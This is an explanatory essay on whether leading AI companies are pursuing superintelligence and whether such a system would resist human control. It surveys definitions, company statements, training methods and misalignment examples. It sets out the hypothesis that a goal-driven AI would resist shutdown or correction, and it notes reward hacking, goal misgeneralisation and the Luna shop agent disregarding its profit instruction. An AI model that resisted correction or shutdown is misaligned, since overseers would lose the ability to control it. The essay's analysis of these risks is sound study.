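# Whether AI developers aim at superintelligence, and whether a superintelligent system would resist human control

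## The two questions and the terms they need

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and for most of that time it concerned mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. It now figures in the public plans of AI companies, and writers on AI risk often join a claim about what those companies want to a claim about how such a system would behave. The combined argument, at its shortest, has three lines:

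1. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. A superintelligent system with a narrow goal would have reason to resist human interference.
3. So the leading AI companies are trying to build something that may resist us.

Here, a narrow goal is one that leaves out most of what people care about. An example is proving as many theorems as possible. Interference means anything people might do to stop or redirect the system, especially switching it off or changing its goals.

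Either premise can be true without the other. If the companies are spending all they can on superintelligence, but the system they build has no settled goals and lets its operators correct it whenever they like, the first premise is true and the second is false. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), reports that the engineer Eric Drexler has defended something close to this, that people can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. It is also possible that a superintelligent system would resist control, but that the companies only want better products. The Star's *What exactly are AI companies trying to build?*, a guide that first ran in the New York Times in 2025, lists several such aims alongside superintelligence, including better search engines, office tools and artificial friends. The companies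 might still build a superintelligent system by accident, one product improvement at a time, and the danger would then remain even though the claim about their intent was false.

A company can try to build superintelligence without trying to build something that resists control, even if resistance would be a result. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looks ahead to superintelligence and proposes "evolving limits" on how far it may outstrip people. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A company could mean all of this and still produce a system that resists, if the second premise is right and the safeguards fail. The second premise covers only systems with a narrow goal, so the conclusion follows only if the systems these companies build might have one. Even then, a system with a reason to resist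 might not do so.

These questions were fairly abstract when AI systems could do little without a person at the keyboard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have recently converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and autonomously found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take over a machine. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof in November 2026, and two groups of specialists certified it within a day, according to the article. Anthropic and OpenAI also introduced new flagship models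 that month, as described in Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is some way beyond that. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common. In a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), he defines a superintelligence as any kind of mind that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He adds that the definition leaves open how the machine works and whether it is conscious. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that these domains include scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom, and complains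 that much of the literature treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Some executives now use the word even more loosely, to mean AI in general, a habit criticised in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

Even in Bostrom's strict sense, the boundary of superintelligence is unclear. A system that beat every living mathematician at mathematics but could not run a small shop profitably would probably not qualify, because mathematics is one domain. Bostrom has a separate label, domain-specific superintelligence, for a machine that vastly outperforms people in one area and is useless outside it. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, exclude the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold for the same reason. But mathematics is much broader than Go and is used in physics, engineering and code-breaking.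 A system that was superhuman in all of these but mediocre at commerce would be harder to classify. The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition does not specify how many weak domains are allowed or how to count domains.

What counts as superintelligence also depends on which humans the system is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way of combining the scores. Genewein and colleagues accept a rough characterisation, in which AGI performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster.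 A machine somewhat better than the best individual in every field would fall between these two levels, though many readers of Bostrom would already call it superintelligent.

Current AI partly resembles the mathematician who cannot run a shop. On the mathematical side, the Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own checks, which included a second, independently written proof checker and finished without errors. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands the proof. The mathematician Levent Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances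 that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. Because the work was joint, it falls short of a model beating all mathematicians unaided.

Most of the commercial evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI systems in charge of businesses. The systems do rather well in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average over five runs. They have done worse with real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen small online businesses that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devised and ran. All fifteen lost money, and together they made twelve sales. In San Francisco, the company gave an AI agent called Luna a shop, three employees and $100,000, with instructions to make a profit. Luna had made none after four months, and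 one employee complained that "she forgets things", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. A month later the shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the AI had cost to run, and was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). By contrast, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports a brisk first two weeks at an AI-run café in Stockholm. None of these trials had a human running the same business for comparison, and many new shops run by people also lose money, so the trials are better evidence that AI systems perform unevenly than that they run businesses worse than people do.

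People disagree about how to interpret this unevenness. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, holds that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field. The remaining obstacles, in his view, are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". On that view, a shop's failure is weak evidence of how intelligent its manager is. But Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a system that runs a business badly falls short in that domain whatever the cause.

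For the second premise, whether a system counts as superintelligent may matter less than what it is good at. Bales and colleagues suggest that "supercapability" would be a better word, since the worry about AI systems gaining power requires only that they be very good at tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, weapons research or making money on the stock market. A system that was unmatched at proving theorems but had no commercial or social sense might worry them less than one with more uneven intellectual abilities that was excellent at hacking and negotiation.

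### How developers train a language model

The systems in question are mostly language models, which developers train in two broad stages. The first is the prediction of text. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The training program compares this with the word that actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model had given to the right word:

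penalty = −ln *p*

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gave 0.05. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text. After trillions of such steps the model predicts well. To do so across textbooks, novels and computer code, it has to learn a great deal about what those texts describe.

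Developers often report the result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and wants to use it, alongside other tests, to set shared safety thresholds.

A model at this stage continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The second stage, reinforcement learning, makes the model usable, usually after some training on examples of good answers. The model attempts a task and receives a reward signal, a number that scores the attempt. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates their judgements, or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct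 or that the code runs. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bales and colleagues stress that the designer never specifies how the system is to do the task.

Developers shape a model's goals through training because they can't write them in directly. The programmers of an old chess program typed in the formula that scored positions, and they could read or change it. Training a language model produces billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to edit them to make the model, say, honest. Developers do put plain English instructions at the start of a conversation, but a model follows them only to the extent that training has made it follow instructions.

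### Agents, goals and misalignment

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in ways that can be explained by goals and beliefs. This definition does not require consciousness or feelings. A language model that answers one question and stops is barely an agent. Developers make it more of an agent by running it in a loop, in which a program gives the model an objective and some tools, carries out the actions it chooses, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next action. In Andon Labs' vending-machine test, for example, the model's primary goal, set in its opening instructions, is to maximise profits and its bank balance over one year. It can search the internet, e-mail suppliers and move stock, and a run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Someone watching could predict much of what a competent model does next from its goal (more money) and its beliefs (that one supplier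 is cheaper, for example).

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket to hear her daughter play in a concert in another city. If the concert moves to her own town, she still wants to hear it but no longer needs the ticket. Her savings remain useful, because they would help with almost anything else she might want. Bales and colleagues make the same point about a machine whose only final goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals in this way, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The second premise rests on this thesis.

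Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system has and those its developers intended. It can arise even when developers are careful about safety, and Bales and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In reward misspecification, the reward signal favours the wrong behaviour. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound, but the system learns a goal that fits the training situations and leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere. For example, a system trained to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. It kept picking up shields in places without monsters, seemingly as a goal in itself.

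Because the definition refers to the developers' intentions, it can give odd results when the developer and the user are different parties. Andon Labs told Luna, which runs on a model from Anthropic, to make a profit. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning and approved days off that left the shop with no staff. The model may be bad at business, or training may have given it a regard for employees that outweighs an instruction about profit. In support of the second explanation, etailment reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. If that explanation is right, the model has roughly the goals Anthropic intended, but not the one Andon Labs wanted it to have. Luna's behaviour fits both explanations, and the same problem arises whenever anyone tries to infer a system's goals from what it does.

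## What the leading developers say they are building

Nearly all the leading AI developers have publicly described what they are trying to build, though in different terms. Most say AGI or superintelligence, while Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", and two companies that use the same term may mean different things by it. Their statements also mix aims with forecasts. When an AI executive says superintelligence is coming, the executive's own company may be helping to bring it about, so it is often unclear whether the statement is a plan or a prediction.

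### OpenAI

OpenAI's oldest definition is of AGI, which its charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, dates the charter to 2018. In the charter, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so for everyone's benefit. It also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The charter does not mention superintelligence.

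The charter's definition sets a higher bar than AGI in the usual rough sense, because the systems must outperform people, not just match them, and do so with a lot of autonomy. The bar is still lower than Bostrom's for superintelligence, since a system could do most paid work better than the typical worker and remain well behind the best surgeons, judges and novelists. But the charter's definition is stricter in one way. Much economically valuable work is physical, and a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would not need physical abilities.

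By 2023 OpenAI was treating superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The post is about how the world should govern such systems, so it reads mostly as a forecast.

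OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the clearest statement of intent in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog dated 5 January 2025. He wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term, and was starting to aim beyond that for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that phrase. He wanted superintelligence because he thought it could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people can manage alone, and so make the world much richer. He also wrote, "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future", which suggests that OpenAI wants more than better products. A month earlier, as Time reported, Altman had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expect and "matter much less", with a long continuation from there to superintelligence.

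Altman's definition of AGI also became looser. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he called AGI a weakly defined term and took it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. The charter's definition is stricter, with "outperform" instead of "human level" and "most" instead of "many". Altman added in a footnote that he did not mean to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its largest backer, because their contract tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

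Altman went further in June 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He proposed to solve the alignment problem first, so that developers could guarantee that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

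OpenAI itself, and not just its chief executive on his blog, adopted the word "superintelligence" in a policy paper of 6 April 2026. The web page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), begins its case with "As we move toward superintelligence". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people even when those people have AI to help them. The summary in Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) omits the condition that people have AI help, which makes the definition much harder to meet. For some years after chess programs overtook the human world champion in the late 1990s, a person working with a program could still beat a program playing alone, so a chess program of that period would have surpassed people by most definitions but not by OpenAI's.

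The standard set by this definition also rises as AI improves, because people get better help. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting their experts to the technology of 2010. If people could use the superintelligent system itself, they could match it by copying its answers, so it would outperform them only where their own contributions made the result worse. OpenAI presumably means people assisted by weaker AI tools.

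OpenAI's policy paper treats superintelligence as something that is happening to society. In the long extracts in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI compares the "transition to superintelligence" with the arrival of industry and electricity, and asks for policies that would make superintelligence benefit everyone. It lists the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems among the risks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI regards the transition as already under way, citing AI's progress from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them hours. A reader unfamiliar with the industry might not realise that OpenAI had declared superintelligence its own aim fifteen months earlier.

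OpenAI's later statements in the spring of 2026 put the emphasis back on AGI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gave the goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. Superintelligence comes up there only as something that a handful of companies might control, an outcome he wants to avoid. On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed the company's three main goals:

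- to build an automated AI researcher, a system that speeds up and increasingly automates research while people can still steer it;
- to accelerate the economy, with the gains widely shared;
- to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its researchers. They don't mention superintelligence, and they write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

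OpenAI still appears to be aiming at superintelligence. The day after the plan came out, the company updated the web page for its policy paper and kept the words about moving towards superintelligence. The automated researcher is also closely connected to that older aim. A company that automates AI research has built much of what it needs for recursive self-improvement, and Altman and Pachocki believe that AI doing such research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. But the purpose they give for the automated researcher is to help with alignment, which they argue is a hard research problem that their researchers will need AI help to solve in time.

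### Meta

Meta named its whole AI organisation after superintelligence. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs to pursue "personal superintelligence for everyone" (Fortune, 2025). The division combined the company's existing model, product and research teams with a new laboratory for the next generation of models.

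Zuckerberg made the aim public a month later, in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He said Meta would give it to individuals to use for whatever they valued, and claimed that others in the industry wanted instead to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. The letter describes assistants that know their users well and glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, but it does not define superintelligence.

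In Zuckerberg's letter, "personal" describes who would direct the system rather than how capable it would be. An assistant in a pair of glasses that remembered birthdays and suggested presents would be personal but far from superintelligent. Zuckerberg seems to have meant something more capable, because he also wrote about faster scientific progress and about new safety concerns that might limit what Meta releases openly. But a system well short of Bostrom's definition could handle most of the everyday uses in the letter, so the letter is stronger evidence of what Meta calls its goal than of how capable a system it wants.

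In the summer of 2026 Zuckerberg treated the arrival of superintelligence as settled. In a July Wall Street Journal article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". He said the primary purpose of superintelligence was invention. In August he published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. PC Gamer's *Mark Zuckerberg's rambling AI manifesto is 6,434 words of high-handed platitudes* quotes him also asking what people will direct superintelligence towards. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that his main worry in the essay was the concentration of AI in few hands.

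Wang took a different position on 22 November 2026, the day after the announcement of the Riemann proof. He wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. He did not formally define the term, but Raj quotes him predicting that AI would vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition. He also seems to think that superintelligence comes in degrees. In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", or of recursive self-improvement without constraints.

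Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that Wang then criticised as "lazy thinking" the industry view that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only challenge left. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) quotes him rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and urging companies to leave the "default path". In a follow-up the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of this, and that his own point was that "this path is not inevitable".

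"Arriving" and "not inevitable" are in some tension, but they don't contradict each other. A doctor can tell a patient that diabetes is on the way and also that a change of diet would prevent it. Wang's criticism is harder to reconcile with the article that Zuckerberg, his own chief executive, had written four months earlier. Zuckerberg had set aside the question of whether superintelligence would exist, which is half of the view Wang calls lazy. He did not hold the other half, since he thought access and purpose mattered as well as safety.

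Wang did not propose that Meta stop. As evidence of responsible leadership, he cited the company's delay of its Muse model, its part in an industry safety accord, and Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement. At this scale, even a small remainder could be a lot of computing power. So Wang mainly objects to one route, in which AI systems improve themselves unchecked and people hand over the decisions. He wants a technology that gives everyone more agency, and he doesn't rule out that it would be superintelligent.

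### Microsoft

Microsoft says it is pursuing "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. The company had relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models, but a new agreement between them in October 2025 left Microsoft free to pursue AGI by itself. The following week Suleyman announced a superintelligence team and published an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He describes humanist systems as focused on particular problems and tending to be domain-specific, and contrasts them with unbounded, highly autonomous systems. One of his examples is medical superintelligence, which would diagnose illness at an expert level or better.

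Individually, such systems would not be superintelligence on the standard definition. A program that only diagnosed diseases, however well, would be what Bostrom separately calls domain-specific superintelligence. But "tending towards" is a vague phrase, and another of Suleyman's examples is an AI companion for everyone, which would have to cope with whatever its user brought up.

If Microsoft built separate systems for medicine, chemistry, engineering, law and finance, and a program that passed each task to the right one, together they might meet Bostrom's definition even if none of them did so alone. The limit on autonomy would still set Suleyman's proposal apart. Specialists that only answer questions would give less cause for worry about resistance than a single system that plans and acts on its own. Suleyman does name superintelligence as Microsoft's goal, but he means something narrower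 and more restricted than Altman or Wang do.

### Anthropic

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", a term he thought had gathered too much science-fiction baggage and hype. His description is more detailed than most other companies' definitions of AGI or superintelligence. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might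 take much longer.

One copy of this system might fall slightly short of superintelligence, since it would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields rather than virtually all, and might not be far smarter. The country as a whole, with millions of very fast geniuses, would probably pass even the stricter test set by Genewein and colleagues if they could coordinate. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, in which case a million of them would be less useful than a million different experts. Even so, although "powerful AI" is the most modest of the three names, the system Amodei describes is nearer to superintelligence than the charter's AGI is.

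Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. It acknowledges that its position is peculiar, because it believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history yet develops it anyway. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less.

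Anthropic's forecast is also its reason for building, because it assumes that someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. That assumption brings its reasoning close to what Wang objected to, but Amodei doesn't regard safety as the only remaining problem. He has also written at length about unemployment and about authoritarian governments that might misuse AI. If Wang is right that the path isn't inevitable, Anthropic's argument is weaker, since its own work may be one of the things that make powerful AI arrive sooner.

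### Google DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, talks mostly about AGI. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, usually describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and the laboratory's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, outlines five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", covers systems about as good as an unskilled person, and the next three cover systems that do better than half, 90% and 99% of skilled adults. The top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming everyone, and the paper calls a general system at that level artificial superintelligence. On this scale superintelligence is the highest level of AGI, whereas OpenAI in 2023 placed it beyond AGI.

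A company can name the top level of a scale without committing to reach it. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a plan for AGI safety that focuses on the level below, systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its researchers have since studied superintelligence in the paper by Genewein and colleagues. This suggests that they take the possibility seriously, but they might study it whether or not the laboratory planned to build it.

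Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, has the least specific aim. At its launch in July 2023, the company said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Achieving that might well require a system that is superintelligent, at least in physics, but the company did not include superintelligence in its stated goal. Musk uses the word freely. In a post of 21 November 2026, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he called the Riemann proof "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence". He must have meant a system that already exists, though no existing system meets the standard definition of superintelligence. Giella reports that a day later he was boasting of SpaceX's superintelligence capabilities and plans. Since Musk applies the word to current models, his plans to build superintelligence could involve nothing more than a better version of what he already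 has.

The founders of Safe Superintelligence announced that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had set up a team there to work on keeping superintelligence safe, left in 2024 to start the company with two colleagues. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) reports that the company had raised a billion dollars by October 2024.

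In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described superintelligence as a system that could learn to do any job, much as a very bright teenager could become a doctor or a programmer. It would not know how to do every job when it was released. Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so this system would not meet it until it had learned a great deal. Like Wang, Sutskever separates intelligence from know-how. If Sutskever is right, a company could release a system before it was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense and later find that it had become so by learning on the job.

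### Alibaba and DeepSeek

The most explicit statement from China came from Alibaba, the shopping and cloud-computing company that develops the Qwen models. At its cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was now a certainty but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, a system that improves itself and surpasses human intelligence in all areas. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from the record of human knowledge, then assists people by using tools and acting in the world, and finally surpasses them by learning directly from the physical world and improving itself. He thought the industry was in the second stage.

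Wu also said that AGI would free people from about 80% of their daily work, while superintelligence would produce something like a class of super-scientists and super-engineers who could tackle problems such as disease and clean energy. Altman had written something very similar that January, but Wu went further by including self-improvement in the goal, whereas Altman had only noted an early form of it.

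DeepSeek, a smaller laboratory whose cheap and capable models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, states a more limited aim. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, which he did not formally define. He thought it might take two, five or ten years, but would happen within his lifetime. He said DeepSeek concentrated on mathematics and code because they resemble the game of Go. In all three, a program can check its own results, so a system might reach a high level of intelligence by teaching itself. This method could take a system past human level, as it did in Go, but Liang did not set superintelligence as a goal.

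The table lists a company's statements in separate rows if the company changed what it said it was building or its attitude toward building it. The last column shows only whether the company used the word "superintelligence", so a company that describes something similar under another name is marked as not using it.

| Company and statement | Stated object | Definition | Date | Superintelligence |
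|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | AGI | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 2018 | Not named |
| OpenAI, Altman's *Reflections* | Superintelligence | None | January 2025 | Named as a goal |
| OpenAI, policy paper | Superintelligence | AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI's help | April 2026 | Expected as an outcome |
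| OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki's plan | Automated AI researcher; faster economic growth; personal AGI for everyone | Researcher: a system that increasingly automates research; none for AGI | June 2026 | Not named |
| Meta, Zuckerberg's memo and letter | Personal superintelligence | None | June and July 2025 | Named as a goal |
| Meta, Wang's post | Superintelligence | No formal one; AI that vastly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field | November 2026 | Expected as an outcome, but not inevitable |
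| Microsoft, Suleyman's essay | Humanist superintelligence | Very advanced AI in the service of people, with limits and tending towards the domain-specific | November 2025 | Named as a goal, in a narrower sense |
| Anthropic, Amodei's essay | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, in millions of fast copies | October 2024 | Not named |
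| Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* and Hassabis | AGI | A system with all the cognitive abilities that people have | 2023 onwards | Named as the top of a scale, not as a goal |
| xAI, launch statement | Understanding the universe | None | July 2023 | Not named, though Musk applies the word to current AI |
| Safe Superintelligence, launch statement and Sutskever | Safe superintelligence | A system that could learn to do any job (Sutskever, 2025) | June 2024 | Named as a goal |
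| Alibaba, Wu's speech | Artificial superintelligence | A system that improves itself and surpasses human intelligence across the board | September 2025 | Named as a goal |
| DeepSeek, Liang's interview | AGI | None | July 2024 | Not named |

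## Whether they are deliberately pursuing superintelligence

A company that talks about superintelligence may not be trying to build it, and a company that avoids the word may be. At least four things could be going on:

- The company is aiming at superintelligence, so it chooses some of its actions in order to bring superintelligence about.
- It is aiming at something else, such as better tools for programmers, and foresees superintelligence as a result.
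- It is preparing for superintelligence because a rival may build it.
- It is using the word to attract money and staff.

A company can do several of these at once, and its leaders may not agree on which ones it is doing. Still, aiming at a result is different from foreseeing it. A farmer who drains a field to grow wheat knows that the frogs will leave. If the frogs stay and the wheat grows anyway, he does nothing about them, whereas a farmer who drained the field to get rid of the frogs would try something else.

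Preparing for superintelligence is harder to separate from aiming at it, because one way to prepare for a rival's superintelligence is to build your own first. A company that did so might only want to keep worse actors from controlling the technology, but it would still be trying to build it. The first premise of the combined argument doesn't depend on motive, so it would be true of that company, just as it would be true of one that built superintelligence purely to get rich. Preparing is an alternative to aiming only if it takes another form, such as studying the risks or strengthening defences against a rival's system.

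The table shows how each kind of company would react to two imaginary changes.

| What the company is doing | Its methods stop short of superintelligence but still make money | Every rival verifiably stops |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming at superintelligence | Looks for other methods | Carries on, unless rivals were its only reason |
| Foreseeing it | Changes nothing | Carries on with its products |
| Preparing for a rival's | Keeps watching its rivals | Stops preparing |
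| Using the word | Keeps the word while it attracts money | Keeps the word while it attracts money |

Nobody can run these experiments on a real company. The available evidence is less direct: whether the aim guides the company's plans, whether the company commits resources to it, and what the company will give up for it or refuse to do.

### Plans

OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is the clearest case, because it fits a company that is aiming at superintelligence better than one that merely expects it. Such a system would mainly produce more capable AI, though it would also be of some use to a company that only wanted to sell more software, since faster research means better products. OpenAI put the system first in its list of three company goals and gave it a target date, which a slogan usually lacks.

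Anthropic has published a measure of its automated research rather than a target like OpenAI's. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. It is also weaker evidence of intent than a target would be, because Anthropic might be counting automated research without wanting more of it, as hospitals count infections.

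Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, closely reads the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The prospectus also lists self-improvement as a risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, because models could pass on flaws that people would struggle to detect to their successors. AI already seems to be speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

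The other companies' plans are less informative. Meta has a division named for superintelligence, but Zuckerberg wants most computing power to serve people instead of going into recursive self-improvement. Microsoft's superintelligence team has a narrower stated goal. Alibaba's three stages end in a system that improves itself, but they have no dates, so they resemble a forecast more than a plan. Google product lead Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. Google might have made this observation whether or not it wanted the process to continue.

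### Resources

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes commitments to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business over terms that run into 2029. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the commitments may look like a bet on something much bigger than today's products.

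But revenue in the first half of 2025 had been only $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A company whose sales had grown more than thirteenfold in a year would need many more chips just to serve its customers. Companies train new models and run existing ones on much the same hardware, often in the same buildings. A data centre is therefore equally good evidence of a plan to build superintelligence and of a plan to serve more users of existing models. The same goes for the $20 billion that xAI raised for infrastructure and AI development, as reported in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba have even more ways to earn money from a data centre, since they also sell advertising or cloud computing.

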